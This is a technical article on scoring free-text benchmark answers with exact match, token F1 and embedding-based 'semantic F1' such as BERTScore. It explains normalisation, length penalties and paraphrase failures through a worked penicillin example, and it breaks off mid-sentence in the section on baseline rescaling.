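# Semantic F1 scores for grading free-text answers: validity, paraphrase and model comparison

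## What it means to score a free-text answer with an F1

A semantic F1 score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the meaning of a free-text answer, which a model writes in its own words, agrees with a benchmark's reference answer. Like every F1, it balances how much of the answer matches the reference against how much of the reference the answer covers. Older F1 scores for text match words. Newer ones match either embeddings or the ideas that a language model picks out of the two texts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words or texts, so that those with similar uses lie close together.

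In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 46.4% used free responses and 40.0% used multiple choice. Exact match, which is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference after light clean-up and 0 otherwise, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Partial-credit scores, which include F1, appeared in 20.9%. LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade answers, appeared in 17.1%, and human graders in 13.0%.

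### Why free text is hard to grade

An open question has many correct answers that differ in wording, order and detail, and a single reference is one example of them. For instance, "The capital is Madison" and "Madison" give the same answer in different words. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, contrasts free text with spam filtering, where a filter picks one of two labels. Once the correct label is settled, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions.

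Human answers to the same question don't always match each other. SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, has at least three human answers to each test question. *SQuAD* (2016) scored one of these answers against the others, as if a model had written it. The human answers reached 77.0% exact match and an F1 over shared words of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

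More references do not always help. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) describes a question whose three references are all variants of "a round trip through all sites in Milan", copied from the passage at different lengths. The answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but scores zero under exact match, because all three references share the passage's phrasing. A zero can therefore mean that the answer is a paraphrase, a different answer that the passage also supports, or fabricated.

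A simpler question, "Who discovered penicillin, and when?", shows the difficulty from both sides. The reference answer is "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928". Suppose four models reply as follows.

| | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "It was found by Sir Alexander Fleming in 1928" | Yes, reworded |
| B | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | No, wrong date |
| C | "Alexander Fleming did not discover penicillin in 1928" | No, negated |
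| D | "Penicillin was discovered in 1928 by Alexander Fleming, a Scottish bacteriologist working at St Mary's Hospital in London" | Yes, longer |

Answer B differs from the reference by one digit, and C has the same subject, object and date as the reference. Answer A uses a different verb and omits penicillin, which the question already names. D adds Fleming's nationality, profession and workplace, which the question doesn't ask for. A grader, whether a formula, a trained model or a person, makes a strict error when it withholds credit from a correct answer such as A or D, and a lenient error when it gives credit to a wrong one such as B or C.

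Early complaints about automatic grading were that it marked correct answers wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers by hand and found that more than half of those that failed word matching were equivalent in meaning to a reference. Looser matching removes these errors but can also give credit to wrong answers, so the fact that a new score gives more credit than exact match is very little evidence that it grades better until someone has checked which answers gained.

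### Why benchmarks compare answers with a reference

The alternative is to have people grade the answers, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 means that graders are interchangeable, and the mean of all 17 had a reliability of .96. On a German mock exam, where 15 or 16 people marked each script, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that ends at 18. Legal essays are an extreme case, and graders have much less to disagree about when a question asks for a name and a date. But averaging the grades of 17 people, as in the professors' case, is unaffordable for a benchmark with thousands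 of answers.

A word-matching formula costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time. An LLM judge is also cheap, but its grades vary between runs. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models grade the same exam answers three times. The smallest model's grades varied by a standard deviation of 0.080 of full marks with little reasoning effort and 0.038 with high effort. This is one reason word matching persists. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents during a conversation, keeps F1 over shared words as its main score and uses an LLM judge only as a robustness check, because judges have their own biases. A semantic F1 that uses a language model to find matches gives up some of this repeatability in exchange for better matches.

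Reliable grading depends a good deal on the reference answer, whoever the grader is. Lin removed parts of the grading instructions for twelve of the exam questions. Without the detailed criteria but with the official answer, reliability among six judges was almost unchanged (0.888, against 0.880 with the full instructions). When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

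None of this makes comparison with a reference valid. Nagl considers similarity to a reference reliable and scalable but not valid, because a defensible answer loses marks for using different words, while copying the reference earns marks.

### Precision, recall and F1

Graders sometimes disagree because they are asking different questions. In *Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task*, Bansal, Akter and Karmaker Santu (2022) asked two people to rate 25 machine-written summaries from 1 to 10, each meant to give the content that two news articles had in common. The rank correlation between their ratings was only 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One person had judged only whether the content of the summary was right, while the other had also considered what was missing. When three people rated correctness and completeness separately, their average agreement rose to 0.33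 and 0.41. When they labelled the texts sentence by sentence instead, it rose to 0.64 and 0.72.

Precision and recall turn this procedure into arithmetic. Cut the answer into $n$ units and the reference into $k$ units, and let $m$ be the number of units that match. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{n+k}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the answer that matches the reference, and it falls when the answer contains something extra or wrong. Recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the answer covers, and it falls when something is missing. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. If the reference has five units and the answer has ten, including all five, then precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the answer instead has a hundred units, precision drops to 0.05 and F1 to about 0.10, whereas the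 ordinary average would be 0.53. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by listing as much as it can.

The measure comes from information retrieval, where the units were documents that a search had found or missed. As *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's $F_{\beta}$ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) recounts, it derives from an effectiveness score that van Rijsbergen set out in 1979, and its general form is

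$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $\beta$ says how many times more recall matters than precision. F1 is the case $\beta = 1$. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, notes that equal weights have become so usual that people take them for the definition, and considers the whole measure unsuitable for most of its uses. For free-text answers the equal weighting has a definite cost. It treats an addition like an omission, although someone who asked about penicillin would hardly mind learning where Fleming worked and would certainly mind not learning the date. Answer D has to pay for its extra detail under any F1 that counts the detail as unmatched.

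### Units and matches

The F1 formula does not define what a unit is or when two units match, and scores called F1 differ on both.

F1 can be computed over many kinds of unit. In *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a benchmark in languages of West Asia and North Africa, the model selects a span of an article, and the units are the byte positions in that span. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a financial question-answering contest whose official score is F1 over shared words, averaged over 256 answers. In *CODA* (2026), which concerns clinical reasoning, the units are words or short pieces of text that match when their embeddings are similar, so a medical synonym can earn credit.

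The unit may also be the whole answer. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) uses an LLM judge to mark each answer right or wrong, then divides the number of right answers by the number of questions the model attempted (precision) and by the total number of questions (recall). This F1 describes a model's performance over a dataset, balancing wrong answers against refusals, and gives no partial credit within an answer. Sekharan and colleagues compute a related figure for SQuAD from counts of right and wrong outcomes, and warn that it is mathematically different from the word-overlap F1 on the benchmark's leaderboard. Two papers that each report an F1 of 80 may therefore be reporting unrelated quantities.

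What decides a match is the other choice. With words it is usually identity of spelling after clean-up. With embeddings it is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Some scores turn it into a yes or no: in *VSPO* (2025), which compares sets of generated questions, two questions match if their similarity is at least 0.7, and the paper concedes that results can depend heavily on that threshold. Other scores keep the similarity as partial credit. If $s(a_i, r_j)$ is the similarity between unit $i$ of the answer and unit $j$ of the reference, then

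$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, s(a_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, s(a_i, r_j).$$

Semantic F1 matches each unit of the answer to the most similar unit of the reference, as measured by $s$, and each unit of the reference to the most similar unit of the answer. If $s$ is 1 for identical units and 0 for all others, and no unit occurs twice in either text, the result is the ordinary F1. With semantic F1, an answer can state the same correct thing twice and lose no precision, whereas the usual count of shared words matches each reference word only once and counts the repetition as unmatched.

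### Several scores called "semantic F1"

Bansal and colleagues built SEM-F1, short for semantic F1, to score their news summaries. It compares texts sentence by sentence and gives partial credit based on the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, use "Semantic-F1" for a similar computation over factual claims, to evaluate systems that split compound sentences into simple ones. They decided against limiting each claim to one match because, if the reference has two clauses and a system properly splits them into five claims, three of the five would score zero.

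A third computation called semantic F1 uses no embeddings. *Metrics and evaluation*, a page in the documentation for DSPy, a software library for building programs on language models, describes a function called SemanticF1. The function prompts a language model to estimate precision and recall, then takes their harmonic mean in ordinary code. DSPy's published prompt includes the question as well as the reference and the answer, which matters for an answer like A, whose "It" refers to a word in the question. Sekharan and colleagues leave out the question when their judge compares an answer with the references, so their judge would have to guess what "It" refers to.

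*Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for classification tasks in which a text can carry several labels, such as the emotions it expresses. Ordinary F1 counts "disgust" as a complete miss when the correct label is "anger". The new score applies the best-partner formula above to the two sets of labels, with $s$ read from a table that lists how similar each pair of labels is. In a test on artificial data, ordinary F1 barely changed as the wrong labels moved further from the right ones, while the new score fell steadily. This advantage vanished when the researchers scrambled the table. The paper, published in a journal in 2026, is not evidence for semantic F1 on free text, because people can inspect a table of 27 emotions entry by entry, but no such table exists for all the sentences a model might write.

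For free-text answers, "semantic F1" refers to both embedding F1, which matches text by embedding similarity, and claim F1, which uses a language model to match ideas or factual claims.

### Meaning, agreement and ranking

Whether such a score can be trusted depends on how it is used. A score tracks meaning if it stays high when only the wording changes and drops when the content changes, so that A and D score higher than B and C. Researchers can test this by editing sentences, without human graders.

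Testing whether an F1 score agrees with human graders requires real answers and real graders, because a score that handles edited sentences well may still disagree with people. Models make mistakes that test writers didn't think to include, and they may seldom write anything like answer C. Graders also disagree with each other, which limits how closely we can expect a formula to match them.

A score can be wrong about how well every model performs and still rank the models correctly. In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact match scored all five methods lower than an LLM judge did, by a similar amount each time (8.64 to 9.72 points). The order of the methods was the same under exact match, word-overlap F1 and the judge.

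Exact match may not penalize all models equally for paraphrasing. On 10,000 SQuAD questions, Sekharan and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on exact match, 86.66 to 85.21. When an LLM judge gave credit to answers that kept the meaning of a reference, Claude Opus 4.6 led 92.81 to 91.67. If the judge was right, exact match reversed the order of the models by withholding more credit from Claude Opus 4.6. The judge may have been wrong, and only a comparison with human verdicts could show whether it was.

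Some research rules out that comparison by definition. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding the best model for a task with as few reference answers as possible, since these are costly to obtain. It defines the best model as the one with the highest average score against the references, by F1, exact match or a similar measure. Under that definition the score cannot rank the models wrongly, so a user who wants the model with the most correct answers has to check separately whether the highest-scoring model is that one.

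## Exact match and token F1 over normalised text

Exact match and token F1, which is F1 over the words an answer shares with a reference, took their usual form from *SQuAD* in 2016. Systems answered each SQuAD question by picking a span, an unbroken stretch of words, from a Wikipedia passage. *SQuAD* cited easier grading as an advantage of spans over free-form answers. Researchers now apply both scores to models that write whole sentences, but the scores suit those answers much less well.

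### The SQuAD procedure

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publishes a copy of the official SQuAD script. The script first normalises the answer and every reference, which means removing differences in form that shouldn't affect the grade:

1. Change all letters to lowercase.
2. Delete all punctuation marks.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to a single space.

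Exact match then checks whether the two strings are identical. For token F1, the script splits both strings at the spaces and counts the words they share, regardless of order. A "token" here is a normalised word, unlike the word fragments that language models read. With $m$ shared words, $n$ words in the answer and $k$ in the reference, the score is $2m/(n+k)$, or 0 if they share none.

If a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest exact match and the highest F1 separately. It then averages each metric over all questions and multiplies by 100. Questions the model skipped score 0. Because the script computes F1 for each question before averaging, a one-word answer counts as much as a ten-word answer.

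### What normalisation can and cannot repair

Normalisation makes "The Eiffel Tower." identical to "eiffel tower". The script removes punctuation before articles, so "a.m." becomes "am". If it removed articles first, it would delete the "a" and leave only "m".

Deleting punctuation and articles also turns some wrong answers into exact matches. "3.5" becomes "35", and "5%" and "-5" both become "5". The rule that removes articles shortens "Vitamin A" to "vitamin", so a model that answers "vitamin" gets full marks.

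Normalisation leaves many harmless differences in place. "Four" doesn't match "4", and "discover" doesn't match "discovered". *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) describes a system that answered "Tim Cook" when asked who runs Apple. The only reference was "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match gave 0, and token F1 would give 0.4. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly named the airline of a jet in a photograph as "Air France". The reference was "Airfrance", so token F1 would also be 0, because the two strings have no word in common.

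Languages other than English need different normalisation rules. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses the official normalisation of MKQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. This normalisation also removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese text into characters. The paper warns that F1 for Chinese and Japanese is therefore not comparable with F1 for the other languages.

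### The four penicillin answers

The reference "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" has six words after normalisation. The four answers introduced earlier score as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Words | Shared words | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded | Yes | 9 | 4 | 0 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| B, wrong date | No | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| C, negated | No | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
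| D, longer | Yes | 17 | 6 | 0 | 12/23 = 0.52 |

Exact match gives every answer the same score, and under token F1 both wrong answers score higher than both correct ones. Token F1 gives every word the same weight, so "in" counts as much as "1928". B's wrong date makes it miss only one word in six, although the date is half of what the question asked for. For the same reason, adding a negation lowers the score only slightly. "Alexander Fleming never discovered penicillin in 1928" would score 12/13, or 0.92, which is higher than any answer in the table.

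DSPy lets users turn token F1 into a pass or fail by setting a threshold, but this doesn't help here because any threshold that passes A and D also passes B and C. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, claims more generally that F1 doesn't correlate well with correctness at any threshold, because it treats a difference in wording like a difference in meaning.

The style of the reference also affects the ranking. If the reference were "Alexander Fleming, 1928", A would score 0.50, B 0.44, C 0.55 and D 0.30. B would now rank below A, but C, the negated answer, would rank first, and D would fall much further behind.

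### The length penalty

D scores badly although it contains every word of the reference. Suppose that a reference has $k$ words and that an answer includes all of them but is $L$ times as long. Then $m = k$ and $n = Lk$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{Lk + k} = \frac{2}{1+L}.$$

An answer that contains every token of the reference gets a token F1 of 0.5 if it is three times as long as the reference and 0.18 if it is ten times as long. The score depends only on this ratio, so it is the same whether the additional words are true, false or polite filler.

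Token F1 can penalise extra words in a correct answer more than a factual error. A copy of a $k$-word reference with one wrong word, such as the year, scores $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.83 for six words. A correct answer that adds three words to the same six-word reference scores 12/15, or 0.80.

This mattered little in 2016, because SQuAD's crowdworkers had to highlight the smallest part of the passage that answered the question, and the systems copied spans from the same passage. The benchmark's baseline, a logistic regression model, used span length in words as an input, which steered it towards spans of the usual length. With $L$ close to 1, most of the partial credit went to answers that started or stopped a word or two from the right place, and token F1 scores those sensibly.

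Token F1 gives low scores to correct answers written as full sentences when the reference is only a few words long. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports that references average 2.16 words in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 2.46 in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. A correct 12-word sentence that contains a two-word reference scores 0.29. In the paper's example, about where the band One Direction are from, "One Direction are from London, England" scores 0.5 against "London, England". Among 448 answers in the paper that people had judged correct but that scored 0.3 or less, 60.81% were simply more elaborate than the reference.

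According to DSPy's documentation, HotpotQA's version of token F1 returns 0 whenever the answer or the reference is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two differ after normalisation. This denies partial credit to an answer that contains the wrong verdict, but it also gives 0 to "Yes, he is a member of the band" when the reference is "yes", where ordinary token F1 would give 0.29.

Length can also distort a whole leaderboard, as Hugging Face explains in *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about its public ranking of models. It had added DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting or sorting facts in a passage, when Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B were current. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, partly because of a fault in normalisation. The script rewrote the reference "10" as "10.0" but did not recognise the same number in an answer if a line break followed it, so the two did not match.

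The rest came from the setting that stopped each model at its first full stop. An answer of 12.25 ended at "12". Stronger models had picked up the format of the examples in the prompt, so after answering they went on to write the next question until they reached a full stop, and the extra words lowered their F1. When the team kept only the text before the first line break, DROP scores correlated well with the other benchmarks. A proper fix required rerunning more than half of the examples, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

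### The human ceiling

Human answers also lose marks under these scores, getting 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for token F1 on SQuAD. The monsoon trough mismatch gets 0 under exact match and 0.67 under token F1, and cases like it account for some of the gap.

Human F1 also varies with the type of answer. On SQuAD's development set, it was 95.4 for names of people and 93.9 for dates, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. Names and dates have clear boundaries, whereas two careful readers can easily choose different start or end points for the same clause.

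A model can exceed these human scores, which are often taken for a ceiling, without reading better than people. The script compares a model's answer with every reference, while the human answer had one fewer to match. The crowdworkers who gave the additional answers also worked quickly, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. A model trained on thousands of such answers can learn where annotators tend to start and end an answer, which no single annotator could know about the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match score of 86.66 in the comparison by Sekharan and colleagues is well above the human 77.0, but this does not show that the model reads better than people.

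### More references and lists of aliases

The obvious fix is to collect more references, but people who highlight text in the same passage mostly produce variants of the same phrase, like the three references about sites in Milan. Si and colleagues note that annotators of Natural Questions might highlight "Lenin" or "Chairman Lenin", but nobody expects them to list all of his names. Cost is a smaller limitation. SQuAD's crowdworkers earned 9 dollars an hour, so at the recommended pace an additional answer cost about six cents, though questions that need an expert would cost far more.

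Because the script keeps the best score, adding a reference can never lower a grade, but it gives wrong answers more chances to overlap with one. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a further rule for references that disagree in QuAC, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation. If at least half of the references are marked unanswerable, the model must decline to answer. Otherwise the script drops those references before scoring.

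Alias lists are an easier source of references. Si and colleagues looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, and added every alternative name they found. Freebase listed five for "Sun Life Stadium", including "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used aliases that its makers had taken from Wikipedia. The table shows the effect on the exact-match score of a 2021 system.

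| Benchmark | References with aliases | Average references per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.04% | 1.00, 14.03 | 49.9, 54.7 |
| Natural Questions | 71.63% | 1.74, 13.04 | 34.9, 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 32.16% | 1.00, 5.60 | 18.9, 19.6 |

The gains seem to be real. For each benchmark, the researchers checked 50 answers whose grade had changed from wrong to right, and found 50, 48 and 47 of them correct, in the order of the table. But the gains are small on SQuAD because only about a third of its answers are names, and no database lists alternatives to answers such as "to avoid trivialization".

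Aliases can also cause errors when the question is about the name itself. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the reference is "the people's club". The list of aliases includes "Everton F. C.", so a model that merely repeated the club's name would be marked correct. Si and colleagues found this while using aliases to label additional training passages, where 16 of the 50 SQuAD examples they checked were wrong, compared with 1 for Natural Questions.

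Huang collected aliases on a larger scale by treating the text of links to a Wikipedia article as synonyms for its title. The largest version of the dataset has more than 11 million pairs, half of them deliberate mismatches. Annotators found 2% of the labels wrong in a sample of 50 from the strictest version. Accuracy was 91% before Huang filtered out link texts that were ordinary dictionary words, which had caused many errors. A perfect alias list would still not help an answer like A, which loses marks for its sentence form and its verb.

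### Recall only, and containment

Another fix is to report recall alone, which removes the length penalty and raises D from 0.52 to 1.00. But A gets 0.67 while B and C get 0.83 each, so both wrong answers still score higher than the reworded one.

Token F1 gives wordy models much lower scores than recall does. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had an F1 of 9.78 on Natural Questions and a recall of 59.28 for the same answers. FiD, a system trained specifically on that benchmark, had an F1 of 53.93 and a recall of 54.45, so it ranked above Llama 2 on F1 but below it on recall. Recall also matched human grades better than F1 did.

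Recall does not penalise guessing. If the reference answer is "1928", then "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 or 1938" has a recall of 1, and so does an answer that lists every year of the century. The 2023 researchers accepted this because they separately checked additional claims against the passages that the model had received. A benchmark that uses recall alone does not detect false additional claims.

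Containment is stricter than recall because it requires the whole reference to appear in the answer as an unbroken phrase. None of the four penicillin answers contains the full reference sentence. D has all of the reference's words, but in a different order. The method therefore suits short references. With "1928" as the reference, A, C and D pass and B fails, though C should fail too. With "Alexander Fleming", all four pass.

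Containment scores depend on the implementation. A plain substring search finds "Oman" inside "Romania". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports substring scores only for comparison with earlier results, and bases its main claim on whole-word matching. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) counts a reference answer only if it appears in the first 50 tokens of the response, which limits how much a model can gain by listing possible answers. Its containment scores were generally lower than the accuracy given by an LLM judge, but they led to the same conclusions about which methods worked better.

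*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of whether models keep to their answers in conversation, counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so "Fleming" would match "Alexander Fleming". The paper notes a known weakness of this method: it credits an answer that mentions the reference only to reject it, as in "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". Long answers make this more likely. The researchers had a language model read one model's long answers in full, and screened the other models' answers with a simple search for negations. They had also planned to use an LLM judge on every answer, but it did not reach the accuracy threshold they had set in advance, so containment remained the main score.

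### Token F1 in 2026

Exact match and token F1 are still in regular use. *BOS Summary*, from November 2026, reports both for QuAC. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, from October, reports both with aliases on three question-answering benchmarks. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, uses exact match as its main accuracy measure and adds token F1 for free-text benchmarks.

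The main argument for these scores depends on telling models to answer briefly, because an answer about as long as the reference has $L$ close to 1 and so incurs almost no length penalty. *Daisy* (Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) presents 741 questions about Danish cultural heritage, each with one short reference. The researchers told models to give only the answer, and the best of five, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 of 0.268. After inspecting the outputs, they judged word-level F1 sufficient and preferred it to a strict match because it handles small variations, such as the use of apostrophes, appropriately.

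Daisy's instructions show where this can fail. The prompt that generated the references required full names, such as "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig" for the hymn writer, while the prompt for the models under test asks for the form of a name that Danish texts usually use. For Grundtvig that is "N.F.S. Grundtvig", which two of the models gave. If the reference follows the rule for full names, this correct answer scores 0.33. An answer with a wrong number, however, can keep most of its credit. The prompt uses the size of the Mona Lisa, "77 cm x 53 cm", as a format example, and an answer of "77 cm x 35 cm" would score 0.75 under Daisy's formula, which counts each distinct word once.

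When a model reasons at length before answering, the grader has to find the final answer first. *BOS Summary* takes the text after the marker "Answer:" and removes anything the model wrote as the next turn of the conversation. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) goes further and discards any question whose answer is longer than eight words, has several plausible forms or can't be extracted. People who checked 150 of the remaining items agreed with automatic matching on 91.3%. That is a good result, but the grade was still wrong or doubtful for about one in eleven items, even though the questions were chosen to suit string matching.

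Speed and repeatability are the other arguments for these scores. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model by rewarding it for answers that overlapped with the references. They considered word-overlap F1 less reliable than an LLM judge for the final evaluation, so they also used a judge there. But training required grading 16 responses to every prompt, and F1 was much faster to compute and still gave a useful signal. *On the Tip of the Tongue* uses exact match and token F1 to check its judge. Its main finding is that models recall more answers when given the first token as a cue. When the scores were recomputed on the stored answers, the cue raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 points and token F1 by 13.0 to 33.7, depending on the model, so the finding doesn't depend on the judge.

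Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far brief answers solve the problem. They asked six models for short answers only to questions about images from six benchmarks, which grade by exact match or similar string comparisons. An LLM judge, which the researchers had validated against people on 570 items, then reviewed more than 37,000 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. The share of acceptable answers among them depended on the kind of question. For four open-weight models, it was 28% to 48% on ST-VQA, where many answers are text in a photograph, and at most 4% on a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers.

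The researchers also tried to use string rules alone to recover the answers that the judge had accepted and the benchmarks had rejected. Rules that trimmed the models' answers raised the official score by 0.26 points, and rules that accepted more forms of the reference answers raised it by 1.06. Together, they raised it by 1.34 and recovered 17.44% of these answers. Many of the remaining 82.56% were paraphrases or alternative names, which need to be compared by meaning.

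## F1 over embeddings, and models trained to judge equivalence

Token F1 compares spellings, so it gives "found" no credit against "discovered". Embedding F1 still computes precision and recall but compares word embeddings, so a near-synonym gets most of the credit of an identical word. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version and tested it on machine translations and image captions. Researchers later used it to grade free-text answers.

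### BERTScore step by step

BERTScore takes its embeddings from BERT, a 2018 neural network for text, or from a related model such as RoBERTa. The computation has five steps.

1. The network splits the answer and the reference into tokens, which here are words or, for unusual words, pieces of words.
2. It reads each text as a whole and turns every token into an embedding. The surrounding words influence the result, so "bank" gets one embedding next to "river" and another next to "loan".
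3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token of the answer and every token of the reference.
4. Each token takes the most similar token in the other text as its partner, even if other tokens have already taken the same one.
5. The average over the answer's tokens is precision, the average over the reference's tokens is recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

Steps 4 and 5 are the best-partner formula given earlier. The similarity in that formula is the dot product $\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}_j$, where $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ are the embeddings of an answer token and a reference token, scaled to length 1.

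For example, suppose the reference is "discovered 1928" and the similarities have the following invented values.

| Word in the answer | Similarity to "discovered" | Similarity to "1928" |
|---|---|---|
| found | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| discovered | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1928 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1938 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

For the answer "found 1928", precision and recall are both (0.85 + 1)/2, so F1 is 0.925. For "discovered 1938" they are both (1 + 0.92)/2, so F1 is 0.96. Token F1 gives each answer 0.5. Embedding F1 raises the correct answer a long way, as intended, but raises the wrong one further. This happens whenever the two years are closer to each other than the two verbs are. (With real embeddings, even identical words usually score a little below 1, because their neighbours differ.)

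Extra words also lower the score less than they do under token F1. If an answer contains the whole reference and is $L$ times as long, and its extra words have an average similarity of $s$ to their best matches in the reference, then recall is about 1 and precision is $(1+(L-1)s)/L$. With $s$ at 0.8, an answer three times as long as the reference gets an F1 of 0.93, and one ten times as long gets 0.90, where token F1 would give 0.5 and 0.18. This is much fairer to correct answers written as full sentences, but it also gives higher scores to answers that add false details, since those details usually contain words that resemble something in the reference.

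Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the most reliable choice overall, but on image captions recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human preferences, while F1 had only 0.32. They suspect that people mostly want a caption to mention the main objects, so precision penalises additions that the judges don't mind.

### Why a wrong date resembles the right one

BERT learns its embeddings mostly through training to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words around them. Words that fit the same gaps therefore tend to end up with similar embeddings. Synonyms fit the same gaps, which is why "found" is close to "discovered". But in "Fleming discovered penicillin in ...", 1928 and 1938 fit equally well unless the network has learned the date. Opposites also fit the same gaps, since prices can rise or fall and a door can be open or closed in otherwise identical sentences. A high similarity means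 that one word could plausibly replace the other, which is often just as true of wrong answers that resemble the right one.

Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they ranked 560 English translations of German sentences by closeness to a reference, once by human scores and once by BERTScore. Rank 1 is the closest pair. These are some of the cases where the rankings differed most.

| Reference | Translation | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore |
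|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of German | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 |
| Hungary closed its border on Monday night | on the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 |
| the car was still running in the driveway | the car was still in the driveway | 299 | 49 |
| a man about 5ft 11in tall | about 1.80 metres | 124 | 551 |
| the majority of staff are men | men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 |

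Some correct rewordings also score poorly, as the last two rows show. Converting feet to metres changes every token, and the network has no step that does the conversion. The researchers picked these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the table shows which kinds of error occur but not how often.

The longer the answer, the more averaging hides such errors. If one token in an answer of $n$ tokens is wrong and its best partner has similarity $s$, precision falls by $(1-s)/n$. With the invented similarity of 0.92 between the two years, a wrong year lowers precision by 0.04 in a two-token answer and by 0.002 in a forty-token answer.

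### Weighting rare words

One remedy is to count rare words more heavily, since a name or date usually tells more about an answer than "the" or "in". BERTScore has an optional weight for this, called inverse document frequency (idf). For a benchmark with $M$ references, the weight of a token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right),$$

and recall becomes a weighted average:

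$$R = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{idf}(r_j)\,\max_i \mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{r}_j}{\sum_j \mathrm{idf}(r_j)}.$$

Precision is computed the same way over the answer's tokens. If a benchmark has 1,000 references, of which 50 contain "discovered" and 2 contain "1928" (again, invented numbers), the weights with natural logarithms are 3.0 and 6.2. The recall of "found 1928" then rises to 0.951, and that of "discovered 1938" falls to 0.946. The correct answer is now ahead, but by only 0.005, and a slightly higher similarity between the two years would put it behind again.

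Weighting can't help when the decisive word is common. "Not" appears in many references, so its weight is low, and adding it to an answer lowers the score even less than it would without weighting. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting clearly helped on image captions but helped only a little in some translation tests and made no difference in others, and they left it off for most of their experiments. The weights also depend on the benchmark's references, so the same answer and reference can score differently in two benchmarks.

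### Baseline rescaling

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores usually occupy only the upper part of that range, because even unrelated sentences get high scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the geometry of the embeddings. They measured the lower limit by pairing sentences at random from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. For each language and network they formed a million pairs and averaged their BERTScores to get a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

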